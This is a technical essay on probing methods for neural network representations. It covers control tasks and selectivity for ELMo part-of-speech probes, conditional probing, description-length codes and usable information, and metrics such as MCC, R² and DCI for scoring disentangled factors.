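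Hewitt and Liang ran the same test on a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. In the control task, each word always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words by multiplying and adding the entries of their vectors, got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. The paper's text gives 16.7, but that figure is for the bilinear probe with dropout. The probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7.

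Those 3.3 extra points on the real task are harder to dismiss than the 0.1 in tagging, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to recover some of what ELMo encodes about sentence structure. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have achieved a good score by memorising.

### Does ELMo's second layer encode parts of speech?

Several earlier studies had found that probes predict part-of-speech tags more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained LSTM that takes ELMo's own word vectors as input. This baseline is stricter than a fully random network because its word vectors are trained and only its contextual layers are random.

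| Representation | Linear: real | Linear: random | Linear: selectivity | Hidden layer: real | Hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

Judged by accuracy, ELMo's second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech from training. A linear probe is 0.3 points more accurate on this layer than on the untrained LSTM, and a probe with a hidden layer is 0.1 points less accurate.

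The scores on random tags suggest another reading. The linear probe's score is 10.5 points lower on the second layer than on the untrained LSTM, so individual words are harder to recognise from the second layer. A probe on that layer can rely less on word identity than one on the untrained LSTM, but it tags parts of speech just as well. Hewitt and Liang infer that it must be using information about parts of speech that the network learned.

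These results don't justify ranking the layers by selectivity. Of the second layer's 10.8-point advantage over the untrained LSTM, 10.5 points come from its lower accuracy on the random tags. Tagging also needs less detail about a word than the control task does. A probe can tag "quickly" as an adverb from the "-ly" alone, but to recall its random tag, it has to distinguish "quickly" from "slowly". A layer could lose the detail that separates the two words and still keep the "-ly". *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on the work, says the result fits the word-identity explanation but "merely reopens the question".

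Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measured more directly what a layer adds to the plain word vector. They trained one probe on the layer's vector joined to the word vector and another on the word vector joined to zeros, then subtracted the second score from the first. Since both probes receive the word vector, a layer is no longer marked down for losing information about the word. Each probe's score was the number of bits of uncertainty about the tag that it removed. In the ordinary comparison, between a probe on the layer alone and one on the word vector alone, ELMo's first layer scored 0.20 bits higher than the word vector and the second 0.16 bits higher. With the word vector supplied to both probes, the differences were 0.22 and 0.20 bits.

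Half of the first layer's lead disappears, so Hewitt and Liang were right to suspect that word identity was distorting the comparison. But the first layer is still slightly ahead, so it would be wrong to read 31.4 against 26.0 as a win for the second layer. The method made more difference for RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers. Part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in its deeper layers, but the information that the word vectors can't supply persisted much deeper into the network.

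### What random tags leave unchecked

A control task can't show whether a probe relies on cues that correlate with the real tags but not with the random ones. Word endings are one such cue, and a probe that relied only on word endings, which ELMo's spelling-based vectors capture, would look very selective.

This effect can be large. The untrained LSTM has learned nothing from context, yet its selectivity with a linear probe is 20.6, about two thirds of the second layer's 31.4. High selectivity therefore can't be evidence that the layers above ELMo's word vectors learned anything. Barez and colleagues write that it indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property, which may be fair for the word vectors themselves.

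The probing data can contain shortcuts too. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets used to probe language models for grammar and meaning, and counted the test items a probe could get right because they repeat something in the training data. For part-of-speech tags in the Wall Street Journal corpus, the share was 97%. They describe these as items that had only one label in training, but that can't be quite right, since the lookup table would then score at least 97% instead of about 90%. They more likely counted words that had appeared with the correct tag at least once.

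Removing these items leaves roughly 1,600 of the 56,684 test words. On those, a linear probe scored 83.3% with BERT and 24.8% with a randomly initialised BERT. On the full test set, the losses that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report imply scores of about 96.8% and 66.0%. Removing the items therefore widened the gap from 31 points to 59, and from 14 to 35 when the probe had a hidden layer. Much of the random network's score on the full test set came from repetition.

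This is good evidence that training matters for words the probe hasn't seen used that way before. It is weaker evidence about ordinary words, because the 3% left after filtering is an unusual sample. Filtering also doesn't produce a clear gap between trained and random models on every dataset. When the task was to decide whether two words are grammatically linked, linear probes on the filtered Wall Street Journal data still scored 64.5% with BERT and 63.1% with the random version.

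### Random labels or random representations?

Pimentel and colleagues had proposed a different control, which keeps the real labels and scrambles the representation. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two controls do the same job. They start by splitting up a probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy:

error = H(T) − I(T; R) + K

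H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag T before the probe sees anything, I(T; R) is the mutual information between the tag and the representation R, and K is the extra error that arises because the probe's predictions are worse than the best possible ones. A low error can therefore come from a large I(T; R) or a small K, and this ambiguity worried Hewitt and Liang.

If the representation holds no information about the random labels, subtracting this error from the error on random labels gives I(T; R) plus a constant plus the difference between the two probes' values of K. Scrambling the representation instead of randomizing the labels gives an expression of almost the same form, and Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the methods are equivalent.

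Control tasks don't meet the proof's condition. A word's random tag depends on the word, and the representation encodes the word, so a linear probe can get 71.2% of the random tags right. The proof applies to a different control, in which labels are drawn afresh for each occurrence of a word.

The experiments give little support for treating the two criteria as equivalent. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 settings and ranked them by both criteria. The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gives correlations just as low. These low correlations seem a better reason to distrust all of the rankings than to treat two of them as interchangeable. Belinkov nevertheless cites the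 work as showing that the criteria are almost equivalent.

In the ELMo results, the linear probe does better than the multilayer probe on both controls, but the ranking of the layers depends on which control is used. On the first layer, ELMo's lead over the untrained LSTM is 0.9 points with the linear probe and 0.2 with the multilayer probe, and selectivity is 26.0 and 4.5 respectively. With a linear probe, the first layer has the larger lead over the untrained LSTM, 0.9 points against 0.3, while the second layer has the higher selectivity. A researcher comparing layers should therefore report both controls.

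### Control tasks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the original method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech tags in a dataset of African languages. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to follow two Pythia language models through 19 stages of training. The control score for part-of-speech tags hardly changed over training, so subtracting it lowered the curve without changing its shape.

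Selectivity was negative at every stage for two of their other features, a word's distance from the word it depends on and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Wang and colleagues explain that both features depend mostly on context, while the random labels depend only on the word's identity, which is easy to read from the activations. Selectivity for both features still rose steadily during training, so a negative value doesn't prove that a network hasn't learned the feature.

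A feature that the word itself nearly determines has the opposite problem. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), linear probes of Qwen2.5-1.5B on German data had a selectivity of 0.29 to 0.60 for inflection, such as tense or number, but never reached 0.10 for the lexeme, the dictionary word behind forms like "runs" and "ran". Recalling a word's lexeme is almost the same task as recalling its random label, so selectivity would be low even if the probe were perfect.

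*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could rely on position alone. To test for this, one control gives each position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

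Some recent papers use so-called control tasks that can't reveal a probe that memorises. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026), every token gets its own random label, so the control scores stay at chance by construction, as the paper acknowledges. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences, and its control scores also stay at the baseline. Such controls can expose a leak between training and test data, but the "selectivity" they yield is just accuracy above the baseline.

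*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses selectivity as a criterion for accepting a probe's result. Its multilayer probes seemed to decode an object's colour in all six models, with the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time. The control probes did as well or better, so the paper rejects all six results. There were only about eight colours to choose from, so a probe can score well on this measure by listing the common ones.

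The best way to control for cues that random labels miss is to add a baseline classifier that doesn't use the network. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds one that gets only short strings of characters from the text, and *Excess Separability* (2026) requires the strongest classifier that surface differences allow, as well as random labels. Wang and colleagues built a baseline for predicting whether a verb should be singular or plural. Using only the last word before the verb, it was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common answer.

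## The same part-of-speech tags measured in bits

Probes tag parts of speech almost equally well from ELMo's two trained layers, and a large probe does nearly as well on random tags as on real ones. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced accuracy with a measure that also reflects how hard that accuracy is to achieve. The measure is the number of bits needed to send all the tags to someone who already has the representations.

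The measure is based on a hypothetical sender who has the vectors and the tags, and a receiver who has only the vectors. Both have the same probe. If it gives the correct tag a probability p, the sender can transmit that tag in −log₂ p bits. A tag with probability 0.99 takes 0.014 bits, one with 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with 0.01 takes 6.6 bits. The codelength is the total over all tags. Researchers compute this length without sending anything.

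The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the codelength must also include the bits needed to describe the probe. Otherwise, a probe that had memorised every tag would reduce the codelength to almost zero. Voita and Titov accounted for these bits in two ways.

### Sending the tags in blocks

In the online code, the sender and receiver agree in advance on the probe's architecture, starting weights and training procedure. They divide the n labels into blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂ and so on up to n, and then proceed as follows:

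1. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Both sides train a probe on the labels sent so far. They follow the same procedure, so they end up with identical probes.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block.
4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until no labels are left.

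The codelength is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, and the sum runs over all blocks after the first.

Suppose there are four possible tags and eight words, in blocks of two, two and four. The first block takes 2 × log₂ 4 = 4 bits. If the probe trained on those two words gives each correct tag in the next block a probability of 0.5, that block takes 2 bits. If the retrained probe then gives each of the last four correct tags a probability of 0.84, they take about 0.25 bits each, or 1 bit together. The total is 7 bits, compared with 16 for sending every tag without a probe.

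With a second representation, the probe might learn nothing from the first two words, so it would still give each correct tag a probability of 0.25. The second block would take 4 bits. If the probe did as well as the first probe on the last block, the total would be 9 bits. The final probes could be equally accurate, and the two extra bits would measure how much more slowly the second probe learned.

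For ELMo, the blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, up to 50% and 100% of about 950,000 labelled words. The first block therefore took only about 5 kilobits to encode, and the probe that encoded the last block had trained on half the data.

The variational code sends the probe's weights explicitly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over possible weights that the sender and receiver agree on in advance, and β is the distribution that the sender chooses after seeing the data. The first term, the KL divergence, measures how far β departs from α and gives the number of bits needed to send the model. The rest is the number of bits needed to send the labels, averaged over weights drawn from β. A weight takes more bits the more precise it has to be, and very few if almost any value would do. Training minimises the sum, so a more complicated probe is worthwhile only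 if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the model.

### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's data, their random tags (one fixed tag per word) and their probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Codelengths are in kilobits:

| Representation | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: random | Online code: real | Online code: random | Variational code: real | Variational code: random |
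|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (layer 0) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

On the first layer, the two accuracies are only 5.6 points apart, but the online code is 5.4 times as long for the random tags as for the real ones. Part of the reason is that confident correct predictions add almost nothing to the code length, so most of the bits come from mistakes and uncertain predictions. The probe's error rate is already 3.2 times as high on the random tags (8.1%) as on the real ones (2.5%).

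Accuracy measures only the final probe's predictions, while the codelength also includes predictions from probes trained on little data. A probe trained on a few hundred past-tense verbs can recognise a new one, but it can't predict a word's random tag until that word has appeared in its training data.

The difference between accuracy and code length is clearest for the word vectors. The final probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because the word alone determines its random tag but not always its real one. The online code is still 75% longer for the random tags, because the probe needs far more examples to learn them.

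The variational code gives similar results and also shows how large a probe each task needs. Training removed hidden units that didn't save enough bits. On the first layer, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, and the probe for the random tags kept 272 and 260. Training therefore produced a narrow probe for the real tags, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to choose narrow probes by hand.

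Some of the gap in code length between real and random tags would exist for any network. Random tags follow no pattern across words, so even the best code has to use the full number of bits for a random tag at least once for each distinct word. A long code for random tags therefore confirms that memorising them takes many bits, but it isn't evidence that ELMo learned parts of speech.

The comparison with an untrained network is better evidence. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. On a larger corpus with 48 tags, the results for the online code were:

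| Representation | Accuracy | Codelength (kilobits) | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 91.3% | 462 | 24.5 |
| Untrained first layer | 95.7% | 294 | 38.5 |
| Trained first layer | 97.8% | 192 | 58.8 |

Compression is the length of the code without a probe divided by its length with one. Voita and Titov use this ratio to conclude that the untrained network gains less than half as much from context as the trained one. But compression rises steeply as codes get short, which exaggerates the difference. The untrained layer saves 168 kilobits, 62% of the 270 that the trained layer saves. It gains 4.4 points of accuracy, 68% of the trained layer's 6.5. Codelength therefore separates trained from untrained networks only slightly better than accuracy does, and the untrained baseline is still necessary.

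### How stable the codelengths are

Voita and Titov repeated the first experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On the word vectors, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the online code was longer for the random tags with all ten.

For the real tags, the online codelength ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits on the first layer and from 107 to 116 on the second, so the probe's size never changed which layer was better. The codelength for the random tags varied much more, from 477 to 790 kilobits on the first layer. Researchers who report the gap between the two tasks therefore still need to say which probe they used.

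The first layer also had higher accuracy in all ten settings, although by less than a percentage point. This ranking was less reliable when only the random seed changed. With one seed, the first layer scored 97.48% and the second 97.31%, but with another they scored 97.38% and 97.48%. The two layers' codelengths differed clearly for all five seeds.

The two codes don't always agree. In a task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code was shorter for ELMo's trained second layer (55 kilobits) than for the untrained one (65 kilobits), but the variational code was slightly longer for the trained layer (56.8 kilobits) than for the untrained one (54.3 kilobits).

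The amount of data can also change the ranking. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) reports online codelengths for the same ELMo task. With 461 labelled words, the word vectors had the shortest code, at 885 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), compared with 1,009 for the first layer. With 474,838 words, the first layer's code was much shorter, at 52,649 nats compared with 92,403 for the word vectors.

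Whitney and colleagues therefore proposed choosing a target error ε and adding up only the error above it as the training set grows:

surplus description length = Σ max(0, Lₙ − ε)

where Lₙ is the probe's average error per word on new data after training on n words. With a target of 0.1 nats, the surplus was 2,765 nats for the first layer and 7,070 for the second. The probe on the word vectors never reached the target, so for them the method gives only a lower bound. This is more informative than a ranking based on too little data, but the result now depends on the target instead of on the size of the dataset.

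*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) still uses description-length probes, applying the online code to a time-series model. Its standard is that a selective probe should not compress the control labels. That would be too strict for ELMo, where each word has the same random tag every time it appears. On the first layer, the probe encoded the random tags in about a tenth of the bits they would take without a probe.

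### The objection from information theory

Pimentel and colleagues proved that a representation holds exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, so they objected to the idea that a representation can encode more or less of it. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the same is true of a list that assigns each sentence its own arbitrary number.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the choice between "the representation encodes the grammar" and "the probe has learned the task" is a false dichotomy. They also reject selectivity as a way to choose probes. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so a probe chosen for high selectivity is one that memorises badly. But people who know a language have memorised a great deal about its words, and Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise a probe for doing the same.

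Two representations that hold the same information can have very different codelengths, because a probe may need a thousand examples to learn from one and a million to learn from the other. The proof therefore rules out reading a short code as a sign of more information, but a short code can still show that a representation is easier to learn from. Later work often accepts this distinction. *Before the Choice* (2026), for example, grants that hidden states hold no information absent from the input, and examines how the network organises and uses the information that is there.

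### Information that a limited probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) redefined information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is an intercepted message in code. By the standard definition, the encrypted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted one, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the code. For anyone else, decrypting the message makes it far more informative.

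Their definition depends on a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about a label Y, given a representation R, is the lowest average error that any member of the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y | R)]

(Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, because the family may only approach it.) The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that comes from seeing R:

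I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues' proof applies. If V is more limited, processing an input can increase its usable information. For example, suppose a representation of an Othello board holds only the two signs whose product gives a disc's colour, and the signs are independent and equally likely to be plus or minus. A linear probe then gets 0 bits of usable information about the colour. If a later layer computes the product, a linear probe on that layer gets 1 bit.

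R² from a linear regression is also a special case of usable information. If the predictors are linear and assume normally distributed errors with a fixed variance, usable information is proportional to R² multiplied by the label's variance. Many ordinary probe scores therefore measure usable information, although researchers rarely describe them that way.

Hewitt and colleagues use this theory to answer the objection. They agree that mutual information can't distinguish a sentence from its representation, and conclude that probing shouldn't try to estimate it. The choice of V is then a hypothesis about how the network stores a feature, for example along directions that a linear probe can read.

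*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, by Pimentel and Ryan Cotterell, calls such restrictions arbitrary and limits the amount of training data instead. Unlike usable information, its measure can be negative. With few examples, probes on BERT and similar models overfitted and predicted grammatical relations worse than a guess based on how common each relation was. Usable information doesn't reflect this problem because it is defined by the best predictor in the family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find that predictor. Codelength does depend on the number of examples, so it complements usable information.

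### What a layer adds to the word

ELMo's second layer has a longer online code than its first, by 19 kilobits for the real tags and 202 kilobits for the random ones. This fits Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that the second layer has mainly lost information about the word, but neither codelength nor ordinary usable information explains why it does worse than the first.

Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing allows for this loss by giving the probe the word vector in every case. For a baseline B, such as the word vector, and a representation R, it estimates

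I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

which is the uncertainty that R removes when the probe already has B. The ordinary comparison, between separate probes on R and B, gives H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R).

Suppose there are four equally common tags: singular noun, plural noun, singular verb and plural verb. The word vector tells the probe only whether a word is a noun or a verb, which is 1 of the 2 bits it needs. One layer repeats that same bit, and another gives only singular or plural:

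| Representation | Usable information alone | Difference from word vector | Conditional information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that gives noun or verb | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Layer that gives singular or plural | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The ordinary comparison does not distinguish the two layers, but the conditional measure shows that the second one supplies the part-of-speech information that the word vector lacks.

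With an unlimited probe, the two methods would give the same result for a real network whose layers determine the word. Pimentel and colleagues proved that the conditional mutual information then equals the difference between the two separate scores. In practice, conditional probing gives different results because a limited probe may not be able to recover the word from a deep layer.

Conditioning halved the first layer's lead in ELMo and made a larger difference in RoBERTa. Hewitt and colleagues' results with linear probes on RoBERTa imply these gains over the word vectors, in bits:

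| Feature | Ordinary, layer 4 | Ordinary, layer 12 | Conditional, layer 4 | Conditional, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Named entities | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.098 | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.076 |

Between layers 4 and 12, the ordinary gain for parts of speech falls by 0.044 bits, but the conditional gain falls by only 0.007. About five sixths of the apparent decline therefore came from information that the word vectors could supply. For grammatical relations, about three quarters of the decline remains in the conditional gain, so these relations do become harder to read from the deeper layers.

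Very small differences in these figures aren't reliable. In theory, giving a probe the word vector as well can't lower its score, so the conditional gain should never be below the ordinary one. But for sentiment in layer 4, the conditional gain is 0.008 bits lower, which suggests that errors from fitting the probes can be about as large as the 0.007-bit decline for parts of speech.

### When a conditional gain is not new information

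A conditional gain shows that a representation makes a feature easier to predict, but not that it contains information the baseline lacks. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) prove this with an example in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*. The baseline B is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the representation R is the square of B. The label is "yes" with probability 0.73 when R is 1 and 0.5 when R is 0. A linear probe on B alone does best by ignoring B, because "yes" is equally likely at −1 and 1. Adding R lowers the error by 0.0257 nats, even though B already determines R.

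Part of a layer's conditional gain in ELMo or RoBERTa may also come from rearranging the word vector into a form that a linear probe can read, rather than from the surrounding sentence. Repeating the measurement with a more flexible probe would help separate these two sources.

Liang and colleagues also found false gains that came from how the probes were trained. They tested whether signals from inside image classifiers could help a probe predict the classifiers' mistakes. They then replaced the real mistake labels with ones generated from the classifier's confidence alone, so the internal signals could add no information beyond that confidence. Probes with a hidden layer still showed a gain in 308 of 600 tests, while linear probes showed none.

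The false gains arose because the software kept the version of each probe with the best validation accuracy, while the tests compared log loss, the error measure behind all the bit counts above. When Liang and colleagues chose the version by log loss instead, the false gains disappeared, but the comparison became too insensitive to detect a real signal of about 0.005 nats, missing it in all 40 attempts.

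The largest possible conditional gain also varies with the data. Garg trained networks to combine the results of several studies, and probed them for how precise the studies were as a group. The baseline was the sampling error reported for each study. When Garg moved the networks to a different kind of data, the conditional gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31, and the largest gain that a linear readout of the full input could achieve fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The networks captured about 95% of the available gain both times, so the conditional gain fell because the new data were less informative.

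## Known factors scored by correlation, regression and feature importance

Researchers who generate their own data know which features went into it. For example, a program can render images of an object from ten numbers, called factors, that set its position, rotation, colours and lighting. After training a network on the images alone, researchers can test whether a probe can decode the factors, as with board squares and parts of speech. They can also test whether each factor has its own entry in the representation. The entries of the representation are called codes.

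Much of this work comes from independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to separate mixed signals, such as two voices on the same recordings. ICA theorists study when the data determine the original signals, or factors, a property called identifiability. No method can recover the factors' original order or units, so codes of 2b and −a count as full recovery of a and b. Some theorems guarantee only that each code is an unknown function of one factor, and others only that the codes are a linear mixture of all the factors. A score can test such a theorem only if the changes the theorem allows don't lower the score.

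A small example shows how much the scores differ. Let a and b be factors with a variance of 1, and let the codes be

c₁ = 0.8a + 0.6b and c₂ = 0.6a + 0.8b

The codes c₁ = 0.8a + 0.6b and c₂ = 0.6a + 0.8b each contain both factors, but together they determine a and b, because a = (0.8c₁ − 0.6c₂)/0.28 and b = (0.8c₂ − 0.6c₁)/0.28. If a and b are independent, the three most common scores for this representation are 0.80 for correlation, 1 for regression and 0.015 for feature importance.

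### What each score counts as success

The 0.80 is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is high only if every factor has a code of its own. Researchers compute it in three steps:

1. They correlate every factor with every code and ignore the signs.
2. They match each factor to a different code so that the matched correlations have the largest possible sum. A standard procedure, the Hungarian or Munkres algorithm, finds this matching without trying them all.
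3. They average the matched correlations.

Here a has a correlation of 0.8 with c₁ and 0.6 with c₂, and b has the reverse, so the best matching averages 0.80.

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, used an early version of this score on 20 artificial signals. In theory, their method recovers a function of each signal, here its absolute value, so they compared their estimates with the absolute values. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) called the MCC a standard measure in ICA.

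Pearson correlation is also lower when a code is a nonlinear function of its factor. If a is normally distributed, a³ has a correlation of 0.77 with it, although a cube root recovers a exactly. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) and *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) therefore use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values and is 1 for a and a³.

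The second score is R² from a linear regression that predicts the factors from all the codes. The reverse regression, from factors to codes, measures something different and is covered later with vision transformers. Any invertible linear mixture of the factors gets an R² of 1, so this score can't distinguish c₁ and c₂ from codes that separate the factors perfectly. Researchers often report both scores to support different claims. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) uses the MCC for factors that should each have their own code, and R² for a block of factors for which its theory guarantees only joint recovery.

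The 0.015 is the disentanglement score from DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed it to replace judging representations by eye. They train a probe to predict each factor from the codes and record Rᵢⱼ, the importance of code i for factor j. For a linear probe on standardised codes, this is the absolute value of the weight. They then turn each code's importances into shares and measure how concentrated the shares are:

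Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

The logarithm's base is the number of factors. Dᵢ is 1 if the code matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score D weights each code by its total importance, so unused codes don't count. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's importances across the codes, and informativeness is the probe's prediction error.

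In the example, the probe's weight on c₁ is 2.86 for predicting a and −2.14 for predicting b. These are 0.57 and 0.43 of the total absolute weight, which is almost an even split, so D is 0.015. If the codes were 0.95a + 0.31b and 0.31a + 0.95b, the MCC would be 0.95, but D would still be only about 0.2.

The table gives the scores for three representations of independent, normally distributed factors, with unlimited data and linear probes:

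| Codes | MCC (Pearson) | MCC (Spearman) | R² | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2b and −a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a³ and b³ | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.8a + 0.6b and 0.6a + 0.8b | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.015 |

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) shows what perfect DCI scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness imply when there are as many codes as factors. If the probe is linear and all codes and factors have the same variance, the codes must be the factors themselves, apart from order and sign. If the probe is nonlinear, each code must be an invertible function of one factor, provided that an importance of zero always means the probe ignores that code.

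They also added an explicitness score, which measures how quickly the error falls as the probe gets larger. It is 1 if the smallest probe does as well as any other. Like codelength, it measures how easily a probe can extract a feature, but it varies the size of the probe instead of the amount of training data. If the smallest probe is linear, c₁ and c₂ have perfect informativeness and explicitness but almost no disentanglement, which correctly identifies them as a linear mixture.

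### Two encoders with the same R²

Trained networks can show the same disagreement. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) trained image encoders on 250,000 pictures rendered from ten factors. Contrastive learning trains a network to give related inputs similar vectors and unrelated inputs different ones. Here, two images were related if their factors had similar values. One encoder could output any numbers, while another had to keep its codes inside a box. On 25,000 separate test images, the results were:

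| Encoder | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Codes inside a box | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Unrestricted codes | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Trained on the true factors (ceiling) | 98.7% | 99.3% |

A linear regression on the raw images had an R² of only 5.3%, so both contrastive encoders learned nearly everything about the factors, but only the first encoded each factor separately. The paper explains that some training objectives don't change under rotation, so they can't distinguish the true factors from a rotated version. When the factors are confined to a box, its sides prevent them from being rotated freely.

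The MCC of 54.9% means that this encoder's codes are barely aligned with the factors, since rotating ten independent factors at random gives roughly 50%. It doesn't mean that the encoder separated about half of them. In a simpler simulation from the same paper, one unrestricted encoder had an R² of 99.7% but an MCC of 43.8%, slightly below the 46.6% for the raw inputs, so someone who saw only the MCC would conclude that training had achieved nothing.

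### The probe behind a DCI score

DCI scores also depend on the probe. Eastwood and Williams tested four methods, each producing ten codes, on images of a teapot generated from five factors (two viewing angles and three colour values). Their probes were a lasso, which is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can fit curved relationships.

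| Method | D, lasso | D, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN, an image generator trained to use its codes in recognisable ways, is clearly best on both measures with the lasso. With the forest, its lead in disentanglement shrinks to 0.01, and its error is higher than either autoencoder's. A DCI score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers state which probe they used. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses boosted decision trees as the probe, with 10,000 training and 5,000 test points.

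### Correlated factors

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and the related field of causal representation learning. Of these, 25 relied on the MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI. To test these scores, Joshi and colleagues sampled factors and calculated the codes from them with a formula, instead of training an encoder. They therefore knew in advance whether the codes recovered the factors, and could attribute any misleading score to the metric rather than to failed training. Most tests used five factors and 1,000 samples, and averaged the scores over five random seeds.

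One test kept a linear mixture fixed and changed only the correlation between the factors. The MCC rose as high as 0.97, although every code still mixed several factors. For c₁ and c₂, their derivation gives

MCC = (0.8 + 0.6ρ) / √(1 + 0.96ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between a and b. The score is 0.80 when ρ is 0 and 0.98 when ρ is 0.9. For negative correlations it first falls, to 0.66 at ρ = −0.75, and then rises towards 1 as ρ approaches −1. The encoder is the same throughout.

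When a and b are nearly equal, any mixture of them with positive weights is nearly equal to both. Even an encoder that ignored a and output b twice would have an MCC of 0.95 at ρ = 0.9, because b has a correlation of 0.9 with a. The 0.98 is only slightly higher.

R² stays at 1 for c₁ and c₂ at any correlation short of perfect, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated factors. But this stability depends on the codes keeping all the information. For the encoder that outputs b twice, the average R² rises from 0.50 with independent factors to about 0.9 with a correlation of 0.9. Joshi and colleagues saw the same effect when they removed codes for correlated factors. R² therefore also needs a baseline here, which is how well the other factors predict the one being scored.

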